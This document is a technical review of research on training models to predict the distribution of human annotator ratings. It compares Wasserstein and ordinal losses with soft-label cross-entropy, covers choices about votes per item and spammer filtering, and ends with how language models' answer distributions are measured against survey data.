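On an ordered scale, a loss that uses the distances between ratings penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Cross-entropy ignores these distances, so a model trained with a distance-based loss might learn more from the same votes. Researchers have tried such losses on photographs since 2015 and more recently on text. But none of the five main studies below compared a distance-based loss with soft-label cross-entropy on the same ordered votes, so the evidence for these losses is indirect.

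### Which formula is the "Wasserstein loss"?

Papers use the names "Wasserstein" and "earth mover's distance" for both squared cumulative distance and Wasserstein-1, and for other variants. Squared cumulative distance is strictly proper, but Wasserstein-1, which uses absolute differences, is not.

Hou and colleagues trained with the squared form. Talebi and Milanfar (2017), in *NIMA*, say they use the same loss for photo ratings, but their formula takes the square root of the average squared difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used the absolute form.

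To make the transport total quick to minimise, Frogner and colleagues subtract from it the entropy of the transport plan divided by a constant λ. When the target is a single vote y, all the probability has to move to y, so there is only one possible plan and the loss becomes

Σ qᵢ d(i, y) − H(q)/λ,

where d(i, y) is the distance between labels i and y, and H(q) is the entropy of the prediction. Averaged over votes, this is lowest when each qᵢ is proportional to exp(−λDᵢ), where Dᵢ is the average distance from label i to the votes. The spread of the prediction therefore depends on λ as well as on the votes. This probably explains why their digit classifier spread its probability over neighbouring digits, since without the entropy term the best prediction for a digit with a known label is that label alone.

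The table shows the best prediction under each loss when every item has one vote drawn from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the labels are one step apart.

| Loss | Formula | Used in training by | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Σ (Qₖ − Pₖ)² | Hou and colleagues | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Absolute | Σ abs(Qₖ − Pₖ) | Ignatev and colleagues | (1, 0, 0) |
| Root | √(Σ (Qₖ − Pₖ)²/K) | Talebi and Milanfar | (1, 0, 0) |
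| Smoothed transport, λ = 1 | as above | Frogner and colleagues | (0.46, 0.37, 0.17) |
| Smoothed transport, λ = 10 | as above | Frogner and colleagues | (0.88, 0.12, 0.00) |

Taking the square root undoes the benefit of squaring. With two labels, the root form is proportional to the absolute difference between the predicted and observed shares, so it has the same bias as total variation. On longer scales, each vote pulls the prediction towards its label with the same strength at any distance, so the prediction puts all the probability on any label with more than half of the votes.

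### Photo tags, ages and picture quality

Frogner and colleagues tested their Wasserstein loss on Flickr photographs, using 10,000 training images and 1,000 possible tags. Tags have no order, so this is only indirect evidence about rating scales. A mixture of the Wasserstein loss and KL beat KL alone on the average distance between the model's top tags and the nearest correct ones, a metric that uses the same distances as the loss. On AUC, which measures how well a model ranks correct tags above incorrect ones, the best mixture gave the Wasserstein loss less weight. Frogner and colleagues conclude that favouring similar tags can lower AUC.

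Hou and colleagues provide the best comparison with cross-entropy on ordered labels. They trained networks to sort faces into age groups, choosing the learning rate separately for each loss. The Adience dataset has 26,000 images in eight age groups, and Images of Groups has 3,500 training and 1,000 test faces in seven groups. The table shows the percentage of faces that each network placed in the right group and the percentage it placed no more than one group away.

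| Dataset and network | Exact, cross-entropy | Exact, squared | Within one, cross-entropy | Within one, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience, small AlexNet | 53.0 | 57.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Adience, residual network | 58.1 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| Adience, pretrained residual network | 60.1 | 62.2 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Adience, pretrained VGG | 60.9 | 59.2 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Images of Groups, residual network | 60.0 | 59.3 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
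| Images of Groups, pretrained residual network | 61.8 | 63.1 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Images of Groups, pretrained VGG | 64.3 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 96.1 |

The squared loss had the higher exact accuracy in five of the seven cases, even though exact accuracy, unlike the squared loss, gives no credit for near misses. The gains were largest for the two Adience networks without pretraining, which suggests that information about order helps most when a network has little other information to use. On Images of Groups, exact accuracy differed by at most 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test faces.

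Ordinary regression on the group number, a simpler method, gained much of the benefit of knowing the order. For all four pretrained networks, it placed at least as many faces within one group of the correct one as the squared loss did, although its exact accuracy was lower.

Hou and colleagues also tried the unsquared Wasserstein loss with distances estimated from the network's own features. The network failed to train well with this loss, and its predictions were close to uniform. They instead added to cross-entropy a penalty that squares each predicted probability and multiplies it by a term based on distance. They call this penalty a squared earth mover's distance too, but it does not compare running totals and is not proper.

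In a third experiment, the networks predicted how attractive viewers found a photograph. The squared loss gave a higher rank correlation with the viewers' scores than cross-entropy for all three networks, for example 0.668 against 0.628 for VGG. None of these experiments trained a model to predict disagreement, because each photograph had one average score, which the researchers assigned to one of ten bins, and each face had one correct age group.

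Talebi and Milanfar trained networks on the distribution of ratings each photograph received. Their main dataset, AVA, contains about 255,000 photographs from online contests, each rated from 1 to 10 by about 200 amateur photographers. They started with networks pretrained to recognise objects and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each rating. The average Wasserstein-1 distance between the best network's predictions and the actual distributions was about half a rating point.

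This network predicted the average rating much better than the amount of disagreement. Its predicted averages had a correlation of 0.636 with the true averages, but its predicted standard deviations had a correlation of only 0.233 with the true ones, so they explained about 5% of the variation in spread. As with the LeWiDi sarcasm scores, a model can achieve a low Wasserstein distance mostly by getting the general level of the ratings right.

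Talebi and Milanfar compared their networks with other published systems at predicting whether a photograph's average rating was above 5. Their best network was right 81.5% of the time, while a system that ran several networks on different parts of each image was right 81.7% of the time. They did not train the same network with cross-entropy, so their results can't show whether the loss helped.

### Similarity ratings and the ordinal log-loss

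Benito-Santos and Ghajari (2025), in *Beyond Averages*, studied 7,890 pairs of English sentences that crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity of meaning. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa model to predict the average rating and another to predict the distribution of ratings. The second used a loss called ordinal log-loss, which for a single rating y is

−Σ ln(1 − qᵢ) d(i, y)^1.5.

This loss penalises probability on every wrong rating, with larger penalties for ratings further from the correct rating y. The distance d between two ratings is the square of the number of votes in the dataset that lie between them, including half of the votes for each of the two. If all six ratings are equally common, d is proportional to the square of the number of steps between the ratings, so the penalty grows with the cube of that number.

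Ordinal log-loss is not a Wasserstein distance, and it is not proper even with unlimited votes. Suppose half the annotators rate a pair 0 and half rate it 5. With equally common ratings, the loss is lowest for a prediction that puts 47.5% on each of 2 and 3, 2.5% on each of 1 and 4, and nothing on 0 or 5. The loss penalises distant mistakes heavily, so it favours middle ratings even though no annotator chose them.

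Benito-Santos and Ghajari turned the other model's predicted average into a distribution using a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve evaluated at the six ratings and rescaled to sum to one. With an average of 4 and a width of 1, a rating of 4 gets about 42% of the probability, 3 and 5 get 26% each, and 2 gets 6%. The method needs no retraining, but a single bell curve can't represent two opposing groups of raters either.

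They then applied temperature scaling to the soft-label model, fitting a separate temperature for each group of pairs defined by majority rating and level of agreement. They also fitted the width of the Gaussian separately for each group. The distributional error in the table is a Wasserstein distance based on the vote-based distances d. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is for the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower is better for both. "Ambiguous" refers to the third of pairs with the least agreement.

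| Model | Distributional error, ambiguous | Distributional error, all | RMSE, ambiguous | RMSE, all | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, with Gaussian | 0.0481 | 0.0311 | 0.1328 | 0.1144 | 0.9425 |
| Soft labels, unscaled | 0.0564 | 0.0342 | 0.1345 | 0.1183 | 0.9377 |
| Soft labels, scaled | 0.0486 | 0.0296 | 0.1123 | 0.1142 | 0.9512 |

On the most ambiguous pairs, the scaled soft-label model predicted the average rating more accurately than the model trained on averages, with an error of 0.56 rating points compared with 0.66. Benito-Santos and Ghajari stress this improvement, but the scaled soft-label model was no better at predicting how the annotators divided, since its distributional error on those pairs was slightly higher.

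Even the gain in accuracy may come from information that a deployed model would not have. Benito-Santos and Ghajari acknowledge that choosing a temperature for a test pair required knowing its majority rating and level of agreement. A lower temperature moves the model's expected rating towards its top label, and a higher one moves it towards the middle of the scale, so a temperature chosen with knowledge of the majority rating can move the prediction towards the right answer. The width of the other model's Gaussian was chosen using the same information, but it did not affect that model's predicted average.

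Before scaling, the soft-label model had a higher RMSE than the model trained on averages at all three levels of agreement, and a lower rank correlation. The distance-aware loss therefore outperformed training on averages on metrics other than its own only after scaling that used the test votes. The experiment also lacked a soft-label cross-entropy model for comparison. Benito-Santos and Ghajari chose ordinal log-loss because an earlier study of ordered text labels had found it better than cross-entropy.

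The scores for ambiguous pairs are also imprecise because they weight each majority rating equally, even though only 69 ambiguous pairs in the whole dataset have a majority rating of 5. About 14 of those are in the test set, and they determine a seventh of the score.

Benito-Santos and Ghajari call their distributional error a calibration error, although it compares the two distributions pair by pair. A calibration test for ordered ratings could group items by the predicted share of ratings at or above a cut-off, such as 4, and compare the predicted and observed shares in each group. None of the five studies included such a test.

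### Sarcasm and paraphrase ratings in LeWiDi-2025

Ignatev and colleagues, who entered the 2025 competition as DeMeVa, compared Wasserstein-1 and cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence as losses on the competition's ordered datasets. Cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence applies the Jensen-Shannon formula to the running totals at each point on the scale and adds the results. Neither loss is proper. The team fine-tuned the last six layers of RoBERTa three times with each loss. The table shows the average Wasserstein-1 distance from the test votes.

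| Training loss | Sarcasm (1 to 6) | Paraphrase (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.800 ± 0.01 | 1.590 ± 0.12 |
| Cumulative Jensen-Shannon | 0.831 ± 0.01 | 1.677 ± 0.10 |

Training with Wasserstein-1 gave the best results on both datasets, which Ignatev and colleagues consider unsurprising because Wasserstein-1 was also the test metric. Its lead on sarcasm is small but larger than the variation between runs, while its lead on paraphrases is within that variation and comes from a test set of only 50 items. Averaging either model's predictions with those of a model trained on mean absolute error made little difference.

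The team did not test plain soft-label cross-entropy on these data. Its closest experiment trained RoBERTa with cross-entropy on the paraphrase ratings and added a second output that predicted which of several clusters an item belonged to. The best version scored 1.66, within the range of variation of the Wasserstein-1 result. The second output may have improved or worsened the score, so this result is weak evidence about how well cross-entropy works by itself.

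With only four to six votes per item, Wasserstein-1 favours distributions with too little spread, in both training and evaluation. Ignatev and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem, that a loss based on running totals would produce blurred distributions. They report that models optimised for smoother distributions generally scored worse, and warn that the metric may penalise predictions closer to what a larger group of people would say.

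The team's competition entry did much better on paraphrases without a new loss function. The team gave GPT-4o ten of an annotator's earlier ratings, had it predict that annotator's next rating, and then combined the predictions for all the annotators. This method scored 1.12 on paraphrases when the examples included the annotators' explanations, and 0.79 on sarcasm. GPT-4o is also far larger than RoBERTa, so information about individual annotators may account for only part of the improvement on paraphrases.

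*LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) extended DisCo, a network that predicts both the overall distribution and each annotator's ratings. It added annotator metadata, better input representations and a combination of training losses, and reported substantial improvements. Because it combined all these changes, the improvements are not evidence for a distance-aware loss in particular.

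### Are the ratings equally spaced?

Most of these losses, like the competition metric of Leonardelli and colleagues, treat every step on the scale as equally large, although annotators may not.

For training, this objection has less force against the squared form than it might seem. Giving each step its own weight wₖ changes the loss to

Σ wₖ (Qₖ − Pₖ)².

For any positive weights, the best prediction is still the annotator distribution. The weights only affect which errors the model makes when it can't match the votes, so a developer who cares most about the step from "serious" to "critical" can give that step more weight without biasing the target. Forward KL doesn't require choosing weights because it doesn't use distances between ratings.

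With ordinal log-loss, the spacing between labels changes which prediction minimizes the loss. For votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the best prediction is about (0.58, 0.42, 0) if the penalty is proportional to the number of steps between labels. If the penalty grows with the cube of that number, as in the study of sentence pairs with equally common ratings, the best prediction is about (0.39, 0.61, 0), which gives the second label more probability than the one most annotators chose.

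Distances estimated from data can depend on how common each rating is. Benito-Santos and Ghajari interpret their estimates as perceptual distances and report that 0 and 1 are about three times as far apart as other neighbouring ratings. But their formula uses only how often annotators chose each rating, and 0 was by far the most common majority rating. If 0 and 1 each had 1,000 votes and unrelated sentence pairs added another 1,000 votes for 0, the distance between 0 and 1 would grow by a factor of 2.25, although the ratings would mean the same as before.

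Hou and colleagues converted their feature-based distances between age groups to ranks, which discards most of the information about the size of each gap. The estimated distances mostly increased with the difference in age. Hou and colleagues state that they always did, but the estimated distance from ages 0–2 was larger for ages 15–20 (0.83) than for ages 25–32 (0.79).

No choice of spacing can correct for annotators who use the same scale differently. In the paraphrase data, Ignatev and colleagues found that one of the four annotators gave a 0 to most pairs that were not contradictory, even unrelated ones, while two others rarely used 0. A 0 from the first annotator and a −3 from one of those two may therefore express much the same judgement, but the soft label records a disagreement of three steps.

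A model trained with a proper loss would still correctly predict this group's ratings, but it would be a mistake to read their spread as disagreement about the sentences. On a severity scale, these rating habits could also affect decisions. Suppose a system flags a comment when at least 20% of ratings are 4 or 5. If some annotators never go above 3, the share of high ratings depends on how many of them were recruited, even if everyone agrees on which comments are worst. GPT-4o and the other language models that the DeMeVa team tested tended to reproduce such habits when they were given an annotator's earlier ratings, and they never predicted a 0 for the two annotators who rarely used it. A developer who knows who gave each rating can model these habits separately before combining the predictions.

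## Experiments on the number and selection of votes

The training experiments so far used the votes that came with each dataset. A developer collecting new votes has to decide how many to buy per item, how to present them to the model, and whether to discard annotators who look careless. Kohli's experiments also compare real soft labels with label smoothing, a control that Pavlovic and colleagues left out.

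### From 3 to 100 votes per item

Kohli took a DeBERTa language model already trained on other inference data and fine-tuned it on 2,179 ChaosNLI items with forward KL as the loss. For each item, Kohli drew between 3 and 50 of the 100 votes and used the share of votes for each label as the soft label. Each setting combined five random starts of the model with five random draws of the votes. Kohli tested the model on 467 other items, using all 100 votes for each. Training on 100-vote soft labels instead of majority labels improves the model, and the last two columns show how much of that improvement the model achieved in each setting.

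| Votes per item | Forward KL | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of entropy-correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the last two columns is statistically significant up to 20 votes and gone by 50. Kohli found the same pattern with RoBERTa and on a set of safety ratings.

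Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the majority label's share, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Few votes do give poor estimates of entropy. On an item with a 62/25/13 split, three votes all agree 26% of the time, which gives an entropy of zero instead of 0.91. Across ChaosNLI, the entropy of all 100 votes correlates at 0.44 with the entropy of three sampled votes, 0.74 with that of ten, and 0.85 with that of twenty.

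The part about KL is less convincing, because forward KL is very sensitive to small shares when a model is overconfident. A more likely reason is that a model can lower its KL a lot just by becoming less confident on every item. Label smoothing does this without extra votes, and in Kohli's main comparison it lowered KL from 0.226 to 0.175, which is more than half of the improvement from soft labels.

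The gap also depends on how KL is scaled. The excess over the best model's KL grows roughly with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities. With three votes, 19% of the excess remains, which corresponds to about 44% of the error (the square root of 0.19). The error has therefore fallen by about 56%, close to the 51% for entropy correlation. With ten votes, the error has fallen by 70%, compared with 74% for entropy correlation. The approximation is loose for errors this large, but it suggests that a model trained with three votes gets only about half of the best model's improvement on either measure.

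A simple correction helps when items have few votes. Kohli added a third of a vote to every label before computing the shares, so that a 7/3/0 count becomes 67/30/3 instead of 70/30/0. With ten votes per item, this lowered KL from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with all 100 votes (0.136). Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but the increase was not significant. With three votes per item, adding a whole vote per label raised KL from 0.160 to 0.209. These results come from a single random start of the model.

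A project would need more votes than the experiment's training sets contain, because Kohli chose when to stop training by checking the model against all 100 votes on each of the remaining 467 items. Those 46,700 votes are about seven times the number in the three-vote training set.

### Label smoothing as a control

Kohli tried five amounts of label smoothing, from 5% to 50% uniform probability, to see whether soft labels help only by making models less confident. Entropy correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, compared with 0.487 for majority labels and 0.643 for soft labels. Smoothing gives every target the same entropy, so a model cannot learn from it which items people dispute.

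The next table divides the test items into thirds by the entropy of the human votes and gives the forward KL for each third.

| Training target | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Majority labels, 30% smoothing | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Majority labels, 50% smoothing | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft labels | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

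Heavy smoothing beat soft labels on the most disputed items, but its KL on the clearest items was more than twice as high. Smoothing also fell short of soft labels after temperature scaling. The best smoothed model then reached a KL of 0.161, but its entropy correlation was still only 0.494.

This is good evidence that models learn something specific to each item from soft labels. The advantage over smoothing was just as large when Kohli started from a version of DeBERTa with no inference training, where soft labels reached an entropy correlation of 0.497 and smoothing reached at most 0.322.

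Kohli also trained on 80 of the votes for each item and tested on the other 20. Soft labels had an entropy correlation of 0.577 and a KL of 0.171, compared with 0.417 and 0.212 for the best smoothed model. The soft-label scores are worse than before by about as much as expected from testing against 20 votes instead of 100. ChaosNLI records only vote totals, so the same person may have voted on both sides of the split, although Kohli calls this a test on held-out annotators. The test shows that the model had not merely fitted the particular votes it saw, but not that it would predict the votes of a different population.

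The best-scoring model depends on the metric. In the table below, ECE uses the majority label as its reference, and the other columns use the votes.

| Training target | ECE | Forward KL | Entropy correlation | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.118 | 0.033 | 0.160 |
| Soft labels | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.079 | 0.005 | 0.171 |

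With temperature scaling, the majority-label model had an ECE of 0.038 and a KL of 0.212. ECE therefore ranks the three models in the opposite order from KL.

The Brier score here is approximately reliability minus resolution plus 0.247. The 0.247 must be the variation in vote shares between items, not irreducible human disagreement as Kohli describes it, because a model that predicted every vote share exactly would have a Brier score of zero. Such a model would capture all of this variation. On this reading, resolution rose from 65% to 69% of its possible maximum.

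Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore came from better average calibration (0.028), with a smaller part from distinguishing between items (0.011). Smoothing by 30% produced much of the calibration gain, with a reliability of 0.012, but left resolution at 0.161. Entropy correlation shows the item-specific advantage more clearly, because resolution also increases when a model separates obvious entailments from obvious contradictions, which it can already learn from majority labels.

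### One vote per epoch on CIFAR-10H

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the votes the same and changed how the network received them. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier from scratch on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 2,000. One version used soft labels. Another drew one random vote per image at the start of each epoch. A third cycled through each image's actual votes in a fixed, shuffled order.

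Training on randomly drawn votes has the same expected objective as soft-label training, because the negative log probability of the drawn label, averaged over the collected votes, is the soft-label cross-entropy. With five votes per image, redrawing the same votes adds no information about how other people would label the image.

The methods differ in how noisy their gradients are. In theory, the noise is greatest where people disagree most. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh confirmed this, finding a correlation of 0.94 across images between the entropy of the votes and the variance of the gradient in the network's last layer.

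They then sampled between 5 and 50 votes per image. The table shows soft-label cross-entropy against the full set of votes, where lower is better.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | One random vote per epoch | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| All | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.494 |

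With all the votes, random draws and soft labels did not differ significantly over ten runs (p = 0.70). With sampled votes, training on single votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons, counting a repeat of the cycling method with a different vote order. In nine of them, all five runs favoured single votes. However, five runs are too few for any of these results to be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. The lowest p-value that five paired runs can give is (½)⁵, or 0.031, and the strongest result would need a p-value below 0.0042. That would take at least eight runs, even if they all agreed.

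The 12 comparisons also aren't independent, because at each number of votes all three single-vote methods were compared with the same soft-label runs. Soft labels scored worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance evidently had a noticeable effect on those runs.

If single votes do have an advantage, it is probably because a changing label is harder for the network to memorise. When the researchers kept each randomly drawn vote for 5, 10 or 50 epochs instead of one, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 respectively. A soft label based on five votes stays the same for all 200 epochs, so the network can also memorise the label's errors. The benefit of single votes was larger on images whose sampled vote shares were further from those of the full set, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Stopping training earlier or adding fractional votes, as Kohli did, might give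 much of the same benefit.

The experiment also repeats Kohli's label-smoothing result on photographs. Compared with majority labels, smoothing improved cross-entropy from 0.728 to 0.626 but lowered entropy correlation from 0.290 to 0.212. Soft labels reached an entropy correlation of 0.391.

As a further control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote shares among all the images, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. This is weak evidence about the value of disagreement, because the shuffling gave most images votes for the wrong category.

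### Removing suspected spammers

Some crowdsourced votes come from spammers, who click without reading, and researchers often remove annotators who agree too little with the rest. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how this filtering changes the distribution of votes. They used the only two suitable datasets they could find in which the original researchers had marked the spammers but kept their answers. In DICES-350, 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and 19 of them were marked as spammers. The other dataset is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were marked as spammers.

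Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator with three measures and removed those with the lowest scores. MACE estimates how often an annotator gives the true answer instead of guessing. CrowdTruth measures agreement with other annotators but penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of annotators, measures agreement beyond chance.

On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy and removing a sincere person lowers it, so spammers never made up more than half of the people removed. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa helped, but they worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of annotators. When more than about 5% were removed, the average ratings generally moved away from those of the sincere annotators. The filters also tended to reduce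 the entropy of the votes, and CrowdTruth reduced it the most.

These filters fail because a spammer can agree with others more than a sincere annotator does. Suppose 70% of people call each conversation safe. Someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with 70% of the others. A sincere person who says "safe" 70% of the time, but independently of the others, agrees with 58% of them on average. Someone who calls every conversation unsafe agrees with only 30%, so a filter based on agreement removes this person first and the spammer last.

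Most of the real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. In simulations, CrowdTruth, Cohen's kappa and MACE all caught spammers who clicked at random, but CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa missed those who always chose the most common answer. MACE caught all of these on DICES-350 but did poorly on the survey.

The study used only two datasets, which is a small basis for general advice, and the original spam labels may contain mistakes. It also did not train any models on the filtered votes. Still, the reason for the failure applies to any subjective task. Questions with obvious answers, like those used for ChaosNLI, are a safer filter because they don't penalise anyone for dissenting on disputed items. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest using records of how long people spend on each item.

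A method that suits majority labels can be especially harmful to soft labels. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) predicts which votes will disagree with the majority and cancels them before anyone casts them. On two image datasets, this avoided over 35% of repeat votes and preserved more than 99.9% of majority labels. Soft labels made from the remaining votes would understate disagreement, because the method removes the votes it expects to dissent.

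### More items or more votes per item?

Kohli kept the items fixed, so those results cannot show whether ten votes on each of 2,000 items are better than one vote on each of 20,000. In theory, a model trained with a strictly proper loss can learn the distribution of votes from one vote per item if there are enough items.

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Capturing Label Distribution*, compared training on single-vote items alone with training on a mix of single-vote and ten-vote items, using 150,000 votes in each case. For the mix, they replaced 10,000 single-vote items from SNLI or MNLI with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten votes each, and trained on the ten-vote items last. KL fell from 0.547 to 0.219 on the SNLI items and from 0.753 to 0.183 on the MNLI items. Accuracy against the 100-vote majority rose by 4 percentage points on SNLI and 11 on MNLI.

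This is only tentative evidence for more votes per item, because the ten-vote items came from the same collection as the test items, which Nie and colleagues had selected for disagreement. Training on them last would have helped the model match the test data even with one vote each. When the researchers mixed the ten-vote items in with the others instead, they saw no improvement. Using 5, 10 or 20 votes per item also made no difference when the total number of votes was the same. In *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021), the same researchers achieved similar results with only 500 ten-vote items.

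For evaluation, one can calculate the best division of votes if the score is strictly proper. With the Brier score or forward KL, the difference between two models' scores on an item is linear in the vote shares. Let V be the variance of the true difference between items, W the average variance from a single random vote, n the number of items and k the votes per item. The variance of the average difference is then

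(V + W/k)/n = (kV + W)/(nk).

For a fixed total of nk votes, this is lowest at k = 1. Suppose 10% of people object to half of the comments in a dataset and 50% object to the other half. One model predicts these shares correctly and another always predicts 20%, so their squared errors differ by 0.05 on average. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of that difference is 0.0070 with one vote per comment, 0.0079 with ten and 0.0144 with a hundred. Collecting ten votes per comment instead of one therefore reduces precision only slightly, while collecting a hundred about doubles the standard error.

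*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations and came to a different conclusion. It compared a model that answers like the annotators with one whose answers are 30% noise, and looked for the smallest number of votes needed to tell them apart reliably. In the simulated version of DICES, accuracy needed 1,000 votes and worked best with one per item. Total variation needed 500 and worked best with 80 per item, while KL needed 1,000 and worked best with 300 per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for practitioners, says that more than ten raters per item are often necessary.

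But a total of 500 votes at 80 per item covers only six items, and 1,000 votes at 300 per item covers only three. A real test set that small would miss most of the situations in which a model can fail. The simulated models also gave k sampled answers to each item instead of probabilities, so a larger k made the measurements of both the models and the people more precise. A classifier outputs its probabilities directly, so a larger k would improve only the measurement of the people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not cover models with soft outputs and that they have not tested its recommendations on newly collected data. Even in their results, the narrowest confidence interval for total variation on DICES came from seven votes per item.

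Evidence from real ratings favours rating more items over collecting more votes per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more consistent system rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Extra votes on the same item also become less informative. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied three datasets in which three people labelled the emotion in each line of a conversation. On one dataset, knowing one person's label reduced the log loss for predicting another's by 0.583 nats, and knowing a second person's reduced it by a further 0.221 nats, a little over a third as much. On the other two datasets, this fraction was about the same or slightly lower.

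Questions about individual items still require several votes per item. A model with an entropy correlation of 0.64 against 100 votes would score only about 0.28 against three votes and 0.48 against ten, because the entropy of so few votes is a poor estimate of the true entropy. Finding the most disputed items, or comparing groups of annotators on the same item, also requires repeated votes.

The evaluation calculation also assumes that each vote comes from a new, randomly chosen person. If the same few people rate everything, adding items will not average out their shared habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters per item on DICES from 40 to 100 for one metric. A project with a small budget should therefore recruit many annotators, even if each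 item gets only one or two votes.

Asking annotators for more than a vote is another way to save money. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people gave probabilities for the labels they considered most likely. With few annotators, models trained on these answers did at least as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H votes, and better by most measures.

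## Observational studies of language models and human answer distributions

The classifiers in the earlier experiments gave every label a probability. A general language model such as GPT-4 writes text instead, so researchers must decide how to turn its answers into a distribution before comparing that distribution with people's answers. Most studies that make this comparison are observational. They give an already trained model questions that people have answered and measure how far apart the two distributions are.

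### Token probabilities, sampling and stated percentages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, researchers can take the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to sum to one.

Researchers can instead sample many answers and count them, either by asking the question repeatedly or by having the model write a string of answers at once. The resulting shares are imprecise. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, the share of "yes" in ten samples is off by 12 percentage points on average. The sampling temperature also matters. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.7 turns probabilities of 90/10 into about 96/4.

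The simplest option is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer.

These methods measure different things. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question. A model could predict this correctly and still answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is the better single answer. Its token probabilities would then be close to 100/0 and its stated percentages 60/40. Stated percentages are enough for finding disputed items, but to simulate individual respondents, a model's answers need to vary as people's do.

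Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities were often far from the probability they had been given. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or gave percentages. This showed that the gap between model and human answer distributions doesn't come only from ignorance of what people think.

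They then compared the methods on survey questions about politics and global issues, and on how likely people were to read particular books. The prompts named a demographic group, and some also gave the group's real answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation between the model's distribution and the group's.

| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
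|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Giving every option the same probability scores 0.363, so all three models' token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess. The ranking of models also depends on the method, since GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on token probabilities but loses to it on stated percentages. Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's distance, which suggests that overconfidence caused most of its error, but it barely helped Llama.

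Some of the gap between strings and stated percentages is sampling noise. Thirty random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If this noise were independent of the model's other errors, it could explain roughly half of GPT-4's gap but much less of Claude Opus's.

How a prompt describes the group can also distort the result. When prompts only named the group, the models put a 13% probability on simulated Democrats answering "very unlikely" when asked how likely they were to read a book, while 33% of real Democrats chose that answer. Adding the group's answers to similar questions to the prompt reduced the error considerably.

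### OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and later surveys

Two 2023 datasets established this kind of comparison, both using token probabilities. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which uses questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Many of the answers have an order, such as "major reason", "minor reason" and "not a reason", so the paper measured the Wasserstein distance between model and human answer distributions. No model matched the general population. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, was less representative than the older davinci, which was early evidence that post-training can move a model away from public opinion.

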